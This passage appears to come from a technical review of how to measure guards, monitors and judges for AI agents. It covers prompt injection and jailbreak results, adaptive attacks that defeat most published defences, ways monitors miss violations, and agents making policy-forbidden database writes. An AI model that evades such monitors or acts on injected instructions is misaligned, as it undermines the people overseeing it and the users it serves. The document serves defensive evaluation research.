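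| Codex Auto-review | Generated cases of exceeding authority, number not given | 9.7% | Real requests to leave the sandbox, number not given | 0.9% |
| Claude Code, tested by Ji and colleagues | 142 actions on ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 111 actions on the same requests | 19.8% |

The first two rows show nearly the same guard at two operating points. Adding the second stage reduces false blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls but nearly triples the miss rate. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is based on only about 9 misses in 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to.

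If each call has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked and errors are independent, a session with 200 such calls has a 55% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic therefore lets the agent continue after a denial and involves the user only after three denials in a row or 20 in total.

The Codex figure of 0.9% is the share of requests that the reviewer denied. Trębacz and colleagues compared its decisions with requests that users had approved, but users sometimes approve dangerous actions, so a denial was not necessarily an error. The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. In an illustration based on internal use, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 720 go to the reviewer, and the reviewer denies 7. This is about 1% of the reviewed actions but only 0.07% of all actions. Similarly, the miss rate for prompt injection depends on which attacks the test includes. It is 0.7% for three kinds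 of attack, including the theft of secrets, but 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are added. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they were not serious enough to deny.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81.0% miss rate does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Their requests deliberately place authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, while Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work. The gap shows how much a miss rate depends on the violations in the test.

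Anthropic's later results, from August 2026, are harder to place on a trade-off curve because Anthropic gives no false-block rate for either of them. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, a miss rate of 11%. After the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier and Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Without false-block rates, readers can't tell whether the improvement came partly from a stricter threshold.

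The same article reports an independent test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, each tried ten times. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without permission checks, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Auto-review therefore reduced successful attacks, but without a false-block rate on the same tasks, the comparison doesn't show how often it blocked legitimate actions.

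## What the agent and the attacker do after a block

After a guard blocks a call, the agent may give up, return to the user's task or try to do the same thing another way. An attacker who learns of the block may change the attack. Only a closed-loop test, in which the guard's decisions take effect and the agent continues from the result, can capture these reactions. Many evaluations instead record the agent running without the guard, then apply the guard to each recorded step. The guard's decisions can't change the recording, so these evaluations measure detection.

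### Scoring recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues, for example, ran no agent. They replayed AgentDojo recordings through a monitor with five general rules. They also replayed STAC, a set of 483 recorded attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking tool calls ends in a harmful one. The rules flagged the harmful call in 347 of the STAC chains (71.8%), close to their rate of 70.1% on successful AgentDojo attacks.

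Recordings give every monitor the same behaviour to check, so chance variation in the agent cannot explain a difference between two monitors. They also show whether a flag would have come in time. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first flag came before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it came at that call. The rules never fired in the remaining 29.9%.

The recordings do not show what the agent would have done after a block. They include 6,680 attacked runs, and the attack succeeded in 1,931 of them (28.9%). The rules flagged 1,354 of these successes and missed 577, or 8.6% of all attacked runs. Kekatos and colleagues warn against reading this 8.6% as the attack success rate with the guard switched on.

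The rules also flagged 938 runs in which the attack had failed, bringing the total to 2,292. If the guard blocked the flagged calls and let the agent continue, any of these runs could end safely or in a successful attack. The attack success rate would be 8.6% if they all ended safely and 42.9% if none did. The upper figure is very unlikely, but the recordings don't rule it out. The rules also flagged 29.3% of ordinary runs, but that is not the share of tasks that would fail, because the agent might recover from some blocks.

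### When a recording is enough

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out which questions about a new guard existing recordings can answer. They replay each run up to the first step at which the new guard would have acted differently from the old one. There are three possible results:

- **The guards never differ.** The recorded outcome stands.
- **The new guard ends the run.** The outcome is whatever harm the recording shows up to that point, plus a value that the tester assigns to an unfinished task.
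- **The new guard refuses the call and the agent continues.** The recording contains no information about what follows, so the tester needs similar recorded cases, new runs or a range of possible outcomes.

Suppose a run has four calls with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the guard acts on any score above 0.94. If the guard ends the run at the third call, it prevents harm at the fourth but not at the second. If the run's recording shows only that harm occurred at some point, we can't tell whether the guard would have prevented it. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, leaving out the timing of harm raised the upper limit they could place on a guard's harm rate by as much as 2.5 times.

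Replay also assumes that the rest of the system stays the same and that the agent does not know about the guard in advance. Telling the agent about the guard in its instructions breaks the second assumption, and in one test where the agent was told, the predictions did not match the live runs.

Zhao and colleagues could not decide from a log of 7,200 runs in a command-line sandbox whether to approve either of two guards that let the agent retry after a block. They then restored the sandbox to its saved state at each block and ran the agent only from that point. This led to the same decisions as full live testing with half as many agent calls, although they worked out the size of the live test for this comparison afterwards.

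In one comparison, *SafeMCP* (2026) similarly scores ordinary classifiers on recorded runs but uses the live loop to test guards that regenerate an action or remove tools, because those guards change the rest of the run.

### Identical without a guard, different with one

Ray proves that the gap in the recordings cannot be closed by collecting more of them. The proof, Proposition 2 of the paper, uses two systems that each propose two actions. The judge gives every action the same score, so its error rates are identical in both systems. The first action is a violation with probability q. What comes second depends on the guard:

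- If the guard allows the first action, the second is always permitted, in both systems.
- If the guard blocks the first action, system A's second action is permitted, but system B's is a new violation with probability p.

Without a guard, nothing blocks the first action, so recordings from the two systems look the same. Now suppose the operator wants no violations at all. The judge's score does not help, so the guard has to block the first action in both systems. It can then allow the second action in system A, but it has to block that one too in system B. The average number of permitted actions blocked per run is:

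- system A: 1 − q
- system B: (1 − q) + (1 − p)

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.5, these are 0.8 and 1.3. A guard that blocked only the first action would let through no violations in system A and one violation in half of the runs in system B.

The impossibility result follows. If an estimator (a rule that turns data into a number) uses only unguarded runs and judge scores, its data have the same distribution in both systems, and so do its answers. But the correct answers differ by 1 − p, so any single answer must be wrong by at least (1 − p)/2 for one of the systems, which is 0.25 in the example. More recordings don't help, because they also have the same distribution in both systems.

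The proof assumes that the tester does not know how the agent responds to a block. If the harness always ends the run after a block, for example, system B's second violation cannot happen.

A second model by Ray shows how far off an estimate from recordings can be. The agent makes one proposal, and makes a second only if the guard blocks the first. The first proposal gets a high risk score 40% of the time. Violations make up 80% of high-scoring first proposals and 20% of low-scoring ones, so 44% of runs without a guard contain a violation. The estimate from recordings is that blocking high-scoring proposals would reduce this to 12%. But after a block, the agent's next proposal has a low score, so the guard allows it, and 60% of these proposals are violations. The actual rate with the guard is 36%.

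A guard that remembers its earlier decisions does better than a fixed threshold, because it can be suspicious of a low-scoring proposal that comes just after it blocked a high-scoring one. If at most 5% of runs may contain a violation, the best guard of this kind blocks an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for the best fixed threshold. Ray chose the probabilities in this example to illustrate the theory, so they are not estimates of how real agents behave.

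### Rerunning the agent with a guard

Ray also ran a real agent, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo under prompt injection. A judge scored each tool call before it ran, and the harness dropped the call if its score reached a threshold. Each condition had 949 episodes.

| Guard | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
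| Lenient (7-billion-parameter judge) | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Strict (3-billion-parameter judge) | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The strict guard clearly reduced attack success, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The lenient guard's reduction was not statistically significant. The two guards used different thresholds as well as different judges, so the results do not show that a smaller judge is better.

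Of the 949 episodes, 560 took place in the simulated office workspace, where no attack succeeded even without a guard. The strict guard still blocked 85% of calls there, and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Good scores on static items did not carry over to the live agent either. Gemma-2-9B, which no other judge reliably beat in Ray's static test, did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of three thresholds. In the banking environment, it blocked up to 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144. In the Slack environment, the thresholds were so high that it blocked at most 3% of calls, so that result is weak evidence about the judge itself.

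Ray then reran the 389 episodes outside the workspace and compared the outcome of each combination of user task and attacker goal with and without the guard.

| Guard | Attack succeeded only without the guard | Attack succeeded only with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34 | 5 |
| Lenient | 29 | 22 |

Chance variation can produce the pattern in the last column, so those attacks don't prove Ray's claim that blocking changes what the agent does later. A blocked call may well send the agent down a path on which the attack works, but even without a guard, these 389 combinations had 45 successful attacks in the first set of runs and 38 in the second, so at least seven outcomes changed. The travel environment in the first set is a natural control, because the lenient guard blocked nothing there. Successful attacks still rose from 8 to 9, and completed tasks fell from 15 to 13, out of 140.

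Chance could therefore explain many of the lenient guard's 29 and 22 reversals. It cannot plausibly explain the strict guard's 34-to-5 split, so that guard's overall benefit is real. The five attacks that succeeded only with the strict guard may still be due to chance. Running the same combinations unguarded a second time and comparing the two runs case by case would show how many outcomes reverse without any guard.

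Even when a guard stops most violations, the agent may not complete its tasks. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested a guard on a live web agent that had to try again after each block. The guard blocked 72% of the violating actions the agent proposed, but the share of tasks completed without breaking the policy rose only from 10.20% to 16.33%. These percentages would fit 5 and 8 tasks out of 49, an improvement of three tasks.

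### Ending the run or returning a reason

What the agent does after a block depends partly on what the harness returns to it. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using the same guard model, TS-Guard. In one, a flag ends the run, while in the other the agent receives the guard's analysis and can revise its action. The table gives the results on AgentDojo.

| Agent | After a flag | Attack success | Task success |
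|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | The run ends | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | The agent receives feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No guard | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | The run ends | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | The agent receives feedback | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Giving the agent feedback instead of ending the run allowed slightly more attacks to succeed but avoided the loss of task success. With GPT-4o, the agent completed more tasks than it did without a guard, probably because the feedback returned it to the user's request after an injection had diverted it. The comparison is imperfect because the version that ended runs also had a separate filter on the agent's input, which could have stopped some tasks by itself.

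More detailed feedback also worked better. On indirect injections from ASB, 86.5% of attacks on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded without a guard. That fell to 26.0% when the agent received only TS-Guard's safety rating and to 7.0% when it received the full analysis. Task success was 52.5% with the rating and 58.1% with the analysis. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent sometimes does not take the feedback into account. The enforcement rate in such a design therefore seems to depend partly on whether the agent acts on the feedback, so a result for one agent may not hold for another.

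A block with no explanation leaves the agent to guess what went wrong, which may be why unexplained denials reduced task success more than explained ones in *LEANGUARD*. Ray recommends stating in every report on a guard whether the agent can see that a block has occurred.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) combines feedback with a limit on retries for an agent that operates a desktop computer. When the guard blocks an action, the agent receives a short reason and may revise its proposal twice. If the guard rejects all three proposals, the run ends and counts as a failure.

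The test has 45 tasks with harmless instructions that the agent can already complete in their original form. The researchers changed only the environment, so that an easy shortcut would cause damage. For example, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser, and the agent has to leave the other browsing history alone. State checks determine whether the agent completed the task and preserved everything else.

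| | Safe completion | Unsafe completion | Ended after retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 62.2% | 37.8% | not applicable |
| With guard | 62.2% | 33.3% | 4.4% |

The rate stayed at 62.2% because one gain offset one loss. Only three of the 45 outcomes changed. One unsafe run became a safe success, while another unsafe run and a previously safe run ended after their retries. Without repeated runs, the single change from unsafe to safe could be chance.

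The guard model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had judged 79.9% of 324 separate actions correctly, the best result of those tested, but only 50.0% of the 58 actions that came from the modified tasks. Most of the 324 actions were easier to judge than the ones that mattered in the live test, so the overall accuracy was misleading. The small effect in live runs is therefore probably due more to detection than to how the agent responded to feedback.

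### Whether the authorised action survives

A block may prevent harm but also stop the action the user asked for. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) followed runs to the end to see which effects occurred. They tested AttriGuard, a guard that checks whether the agent would still propose the same call if outside text influenced it less. If the call matches, it passes automatically; otherwise it goes to further review.

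In 24 constructed cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of 240 authorised calls and 36.3% of 240 unauthorised ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and on these verdicts alone the guard appears to have no value.

The live test gave a different result. It used 14 tasks in three settings: no added text, outside text that agreed with the user's request, and outside text that conflicted with it. Ahad and colleagues ran each task five times per setting with the guard on and five times with it off, 420 runs in total. When the text conflicted with the request, the unauthorised effect occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the guard and 2 of 70 with it. The two results do not contradict each other, because the live tasks differ from the constructed cases, but the verdicts would have been a poor guide to the live outcome.

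Ahad and colleagues predicted that the guard would prevent more authorised outcomes when the outside text conflicted with the user than when it agreed, but the result went the other way. With conflicting text, the authorised outcome occurred in 38 of 70 runs without the guard and 47 of 70 with it. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 39, so it is unclear whether the guard helped.

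The outcome after a block depended strongly on whether the blocked proposal was authorised. In the runs with conflicting text, the guard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. The guard also blocked nine authorised proposals, and the authorised effect was lost in all nine. A likely reason is that the agent can fall back on the user's request after an unauthorised call fails, but has nothing better to propose if the correct call fails. The numbers are small, and several of the nine may come from repeated runs of one task.

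In 13 of the 420 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's task check even though the authorised effect had not been preserved, so ordinary task scores would not have shown these losses.

The live runs also exposed a fault that recordings could not have revealed, because only a block triggered it. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, a block could make the guard skip its usual check on the next group of tool calls. This affected 18 of 168 sensitive calls. Fifteen did what the user had authorised, but two produced the unauthorised effect. A small code change restored the check.

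### Attackers who respond to the guard

All of these experiments used attacks fixed in advance. Ahad and colleagues point out that their conflicting text was one fixed instruction, not the worst an attacker could devise. Real attackers can study a guard, see which attempts fail and change their approach.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The same thing happened on a smaller scale to one of Wang's guards for the Reflexion loop.

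A guard's error rates can therefore change as soon as somebody has a reason to change them. Ray calculates how this affects a guard calibrated on ordinary violations. Suppose the calibration guarantees that at most a share δ of runs will be unsafe, a run has H steps, and the attacker can raise the guard's miss rate by at most η at any step by altering the text its judge reads. The guarantee then weakens to:

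- share of unsafe runs ≤ δ + H × η

In Ray's test, a single alteration, used unchanged for all 11 judges, raised the miss rate of 8 of them by 20 to 60 percentage points. Even a 20-point increase brings the limit to 100% in a five-step run, so the calibration no longer rules out every run being unsafe.

A fixed set of attacks gives an upper estimate of how well a guard enforces its policy against a determined attacker. The test result is the guard's average block rate, where the block rate for each attack is the share of runs in which the guard stops it. An attacker who adapts will look for the attack with the lowest block rate. If the attacker can use every attack in the test, that lowest rate cannot be above the average, and access to attacks outside the test can lower it further but cannot raise it. Suppose a guard always stops 19 of the 20 attacks in a test and never stops the last. The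 reported rate is 95%, but an attacker who discovers the twentieth attack will succeed every time.

How close an attacker comes to that worst case depends on what they know about the guard, how many attempts they get and whether they can see the results. A result against adaptive attacks is hard to interpret unless the report states all three. Even then, it is an upper estimate of the guard's effectiveness, since a more skilled attacker might do better. The bias does not apply to accidental violations. An agent that misreads an invoice is not searching for a weakness in the guard, so a representative fixed set of such mistakes can give a fair estimate, as long as the test lets the agent retry after a block.

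## Language models as adjudicators of attack success

When a state check can't determine whether an attack succeeded, testers rely on a language model to judge. Its mistakes directly affect the measured attack success rate, and the resulting error can be larger than the differences between the guards under test.

### When a test needs an adjudicator

Cases usually need an adjudicator when the harm consists of words, as under the personal-data rule, or when nobody has written down the correct result. Im (2026) points out in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* that a benchmark stores the right final database for each task, while a company running a customer-service agent has no such answer to compare with. Companies therefore often have a language model read the conversation and return "pass" or "fail".

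A tester may also want to know about behaviour that leaves no lasting effect. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) displays malicious instructions in pop-ups, chat messages and emails to agents that operate a browser or a whole computer. It measures how often agents attempt the attacker's task and how often they complete it. A failed attempt may change nothing on the computer, so the log of the agent's actions is the main evidence.

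### Building an adjudicator

Evaluators first have to decide what to give the model. Cao and colleagues supply the attacker's task, the user's task and the agent's log. Im supplies the customer's reason for making contact, the conversation, and the tool calls with their results. To save space, Im's main experiment kept only the first 600 characters of each tool result and cut the middle out of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. Of 120 transcripts that people later labelled, 57 were over that limit.

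The verdict depends on the rubric. VPI-Bench prompts the model to break the attacker's task into steps, establish what the user wanted, and search the log for actions that fit the attacker's task before deciding. Any such action counts as an attempt, but the attack counts as completed only if the agent carries out every step. If the attacker's task is to upload a private file and then delete it, an agent that only uploads the file has not completed the attack under this rubric, even though the data has leaked.

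Many testers combine several verdicts. Cao and colleagues ask three models and accept the answer that at least two give. Im calls one model twice and passes the run if either call passes it. In the experiment on halting the Reflexion loop, Wang uses two different models and requires a majority, which means both must agree.

The voting rule can matter as much as the choice of model. Suppose two adjudicators each recognise 80% of successful attacks and wrongly report success in 5% of failed ones, and their errors are independent. If both must report success, the pair recognises 64% of successful attacks and wrongly reports success in 0.25% of failed ones. If one report is enough, the figures are 96% and 9.75%. In Im's experiment, the tie rule hardly mattered because the two calls disagreed in only about 2% of runs.

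### Consistent verdicts that disagree with the database

Im's 2,160 runs cover 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, with two agent models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from 2025), four guard settings and three repetitions. There was no attacker, so any violations were the agents' own mistakes. In one run, the agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the policy did not allow it. The benchmark's state check failed the run because the final database was wrong, but the adjudicator, GPT-4.1 mini, passed it after reading a polite conversation that ended smoothly.

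When the adjudicator judged the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the state check on only 56.2% of runs. The adjudicator passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the state check failed, and it failed 17 runs that the state check passed.

By these counts, the adjudicator passed about 96% of all runs. A program that automatically passed every run would have agreed with the state check 53.4% of the time, only three percentage points less than the adjudicator. It would also have given the same verdicts each time it was run, so high self-agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

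The state check can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs by hand without seeing any scorer's verdict. For each run, they judged whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it made the right decision about changing data. The third judgement covers both changes the agent should not have made and changes it failed to make.

The two annotators found policy compliance hard to judge. They agreed on 65% of runs at first and on 74% after narrowing the question to the state at the end of the conversation. Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, stayed at about 0.3, compared with 0.69 for task correctness and 0.48 for decisions about changing data. The annotators settled the remaining disagreements in a meeting. Always answering "compliant" would have matched an estimated 68.8% of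 the final policy-compliance labels, more than any scorer in the main comparison matched. Im therefore does not rank the scorers on policy compliance.

### Eleven forbidden writes

In 11 of the labelled runs, the annotators confirmed that the agent had changed the database when it should not have. The adjudicator passed all 11 in the main experiment. Im then repeated the test with full transcripts, with and without the policy document, and with two stronger models.

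| Scorer | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changing data caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Boundary check | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| State check | 0 | 40 | 9 |

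Neither the full transcript nor the policy helped the weaker models much, so missing information does not explain their results. GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better without the policy. The policy made it stricter, so it caught every forbidden write but also wrongly failed 40 of the 55 runs in which the agent had done everything right.

Eleven cases are too few for precise estimates. Six passes out of 11 are compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 83%, and several of the cases may come from the same task. The finding that the weaker models fail is better supported. The annotators had agreed on 10 of the 11 cases before their meeting, and the main adjudicator passed all 10.

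### A check that compares two facts

The boundary check in the table makes no model call. It compares whether the task calls for a write, meaning a change to the database, with whether a write took effect. The result is one of four labels:

| | A write took effect | No write took effect |
|---|---|---|
| **The task calls for a write** | Correct action | Missed action |
| **The task calls for no write** | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

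The check scored perfectly on the 11 forbidden writes because Im selected them as writes in tasks that called for none, which is what the check detects. Its result on all 53 wrong decisions is more informative. It caught 24 of them: the 11 forbidden writes and 13 cases in which the agent failed to make a necessary change. In 25 of the 29 it missed, a write was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For example, if a customer asks to return a lamp and the agent returns a desk, the check labels the run a correct action.

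The check also has an advantage over the adjudicators because it uses the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a task calls for a write. Im did not test an adjudicator with this fact in its prompt, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of having the fact from the benefit of using fixed code. No adjudicator was significantly better than the check on overall agreement with the human labels for task correctness and data changes, though GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy came close.

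Im suggests that a company without an answer key could specify for each type of request whether a write should occur. That would not be enough for the forbidden cancellation, because the airline allows only some cancellations. Someone would have to specify the expected result for each case, or write code that determines it from the booking.

### A guard that could not see the evidence

Im's four guard settings tested whether a second model could prevent forbidden writes. Each setting added something to the one before:

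- **No guard.** Every write goes ahead.
- **Verification.** GPT-4.1 mini checks each proposed write against the policy and logs any objection, but the write still goes ahead.
- **Correction.** The agent receives the objection and can redraft the write up to twice. The last draft goes ahead even if the verifier still objects.
- **Safe termination.** If the last draft still fails, the guard blocks it, ends the run and hands the case to a human.

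Verification alone only logs, and only safe termination can block a write outright. Without a guard, agents made a forbidden write in 60 of 540 runs (11.1%), 58 of them in the airline setting. Im compared these runs with the 540 that had all three safeguards. For GPT-4.1 in the airline setting, nine forbidden writes occurred only without the guard and nine only with it. For GPT-4.1 mini, the counts were 11 and 4. Neither difference was statistically significant.

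The retail setting had almost no forbidden writes to prevent. Judged by the boundary check, the full guard turned 17 of GPT-4.1's correct outcomes there into incorrect ones and 4 incorrect outcomes into correct ones. After correction for the eight tests, this difference was not significant either.

Two of the retail runs show how the guard could do harm. The verifier read only a summary of the conversation, which contained the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages. If the summary was longer than 6,000 characters, it covered only the last eight messages. In one run, the customer wanted to modify an order, which was allowed because the order was still pending. The order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so the summary left it out. The verifier rejected the change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status, and the guard ended the run. In the other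 run, the summary left out the messages in which the customer proved their identity, and the verifier kept rejecting legitimate requests until the agent gave up.

The state check failed both runs, and the adjudicator passed both. The adjudicator therefore hid wrongful blocks as well as forbidden writes.

Im neither repeated the experiment with a corrected summary nor counted how many other runs had the same fault. The guard also used its power to block in only 15 of 540 runs. The result is evidence about this verifier with this summary, so it doesn't show that a well-informed guard would fail.

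### Why VPI-Bench reports much better agreement

Cao and colleagues checked their adjudicators against their own reading of 100 randomly selected logs.

| Adjudicator | Correct on attempts | Correct on completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| Majority of the three | 98% | 95% |

Several differences could explain the gap between these results and Im's. The adjudicators in VPI-Bench are given the attacker's exact goal and check for specific actions unrelated to the user's request, such as uploading a file of bank details while shopping for glasses. In Im's cancellation example, the customer had asked for the forbidden action, and the adjudicator had to infer from a long policy that the agent should have refused. Cao and colleagues also used larger models than Im's main adjudicator. Neither study varied these factors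 one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

The studies also differ in what they compare the models' verdicts against. Cao and colleagues labelled the same logs that the models read. Their result shows that the models interpret a log much as a person does, but it can't reveal an error in the log itself. If the log records an upload as complete when the server rejected it, the person and the models may all count it as a success.

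When most cases have the same outcome, an adjudicator can have high accuracy and still often misjudge the rest. Suppose the attack succeeded in 90 of the 100 logs. An adjudicator with 95% accuracy could make all five of its errors on the other ten, and so report half of the failed attacks as successes. Cao and colleagues do not give the balance of outcomes in their sample, and the rates in the benchmark vary widely. Browser agents attempted nearly every attack on the shopping, travel and news sites, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, controlling a whole computer, completed none on the news site. A guard makes more attacks fail, so accuracy measured on unguarded runs may not hold for guarded ones.

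### Precision, recall and the reported rate

Precision and recall avoid this problem. Precision is the share of reported successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that the adjudicator reports. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both for four scorers on 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, using the majority judgment of three human annotators as the reference. One scorer was a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, trained for this purpose. The other three were small general-purpose models that answered a short yes-or-no question about whether the response complied with the request.

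| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Share of responses reported harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The last column follows from Gao's other figures, which imply that the annotators labeled 270 of the responses harmful. The attack success rate for the same responses would therefore be 3% or 53%, depending on the scorer. Gao did not tune the prompts or test a large model, so better adjudicators may well avoid such low recall.

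Gao recommends publishing a corrected rate:

- corrected rate = reported rate × precision

The correction gives 44% for the classifier, close to the true 45%, but 8% for Qwen2.5-7B, which is no improvement. The reported rate times precision counts only the successes the scorer correctly identified, so it equals the true rate times recall. The correction removes false alarms but cannot restore successes the scorer missed, as Gao acknowledges.

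Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, applied the same correction to several attacks on chatbots. They collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open-weight models. One attack, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the scorer flags any response. In the comparison Schwinn and colleagues highlight, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks and the lowest after correction.

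Repeated attempts give a scorer many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 harmless responses is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. An agent test that lets the attacker retry until the adjudicator reports success has the same problem.

The corrected rates can't account for harmful responses that the automatic scorer missed, because the annotators labelled only the responses it had flagged. The paper reports that 1,437 of the flagged responses were really harmful, which is 22% of the total, but it prints the share as 78%. The 22% figure fits the paper's remark that milder ratings were more common.

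Schwinn and colleagues also found that adding more scorers did little to help. Voting can correct errors that scorers make independently, but the scorers they tested tended to make the same errors. On some kinds of request, four safety scorers agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. In a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, when three of the scorers were wrong about a response, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time.

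Both studies concern harmful text, not actions. Deciding whether a response gives usable instructions for a crime is a different task from deciding whether an agent sent a payment, so the error rates do not carry over to agent tests, although the same arithmetic applies.

### Agreement between models, and a model that knows the answer

Wang's adjudicators, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had a κ of 0.61 on runs that the guard had not blocked, based on a sample of 50 examples. If chance agreement was about 50%, the two models agreed on roughly 80% of those runs. Counting blocked runs as agreement raises κ to 0.70, but Wang automatically scored those runs as failed attacks, so neither model had to judge them. Wang reports no comparison with human labels, so κ shows the models' agreement with each other but not their accuracy.

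Because the two models sometimes disagreed, the measured benefit of halting depends partly on the voting rule. An attack counted as successful only if both models classified it as successful, so every split verdict counted as a failed attack. If the models split on a fifth of the runs with halting off, accepting either verdict would have raised the attack success rate there from 48.3% to about 68%. With halting on, the guard blocked most runs before the models could disagree, so the 10.8% rate would probably change less, and halting would still look effective.

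Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 coding-agent runs, each built either to break a rule or to comply with it. They made the adjudicator's task easier by giving it each run's true label, along with whether the guard had intervened, what feedback the agent received and what the agent did next. With the label supplied, the adjudicator only had to decide whether the agent had returned to compliance or whether the guard had disrupted permitted work. By this measure, ActPlane's outcome was correct in 75.8% of runs.

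The researchers reviewed 50 random verdicts, along with others that the adjudicator had marked for a second look, and agreed with all of them. With no errors in the 50 random verdicts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Telling the adjudicator the label makes sense when the tester has planted the violations. It doesn't work for violations that nobody knew about in advance, and the review didn't measure how well the same model would find them.

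### Correcting a measured attack success rate

If a tester knows how often the adjudicator errs, a formula can correct for both kinds of error at once. It uses two rates:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of successful attacks that the adjudicator reports as successful. It is the same as recall.
- **Specificity** is the share of failed attacks that the adjudicator reports as failed.

Unlike precision, neither rate depends directly on how common successful attacks are. The observed attack success rate combines correctly reported successes with false alarms:

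- observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

- true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an adjudicator has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, and a guard lowers the true attack success rate from 60% to 19.5%. Without the guard, the measured success rate is 0.60 × 60% + 0.05 × 40%, or 38%. With the guard, it is 0.60 × 19.5% + 0.05 × 80.5%, or 15.7%. The measured rate falls by only about 22 percentage points, although the true rate falls by 40.5. Applying the formula to the measured rates recovers the true ones, since (0.38 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.55 is 60% and (0.157 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.55 is about 19.5%.

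If the adjudicator's error rates are the same for both guards, the measured difference in their attack success rates is the true difference multiplied by the formula's denominator, here 0.55. Even if a guard stops every attack, an adjudicator with a specificity of 0.95 will report about 5% attack success. If the observed rate is 3%, the formula gives a negative answer, because of chance or a wrong estimate of specificity.

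Dividing by a number below 1 magnifies uncertainty. Suppose the sensitivity of 0.60 comes from 50 human-labelled successful attacks. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.46 to 0.74, so the corrected rate for an observed 38% could be from 48% to 80%, before allowing for other errors.

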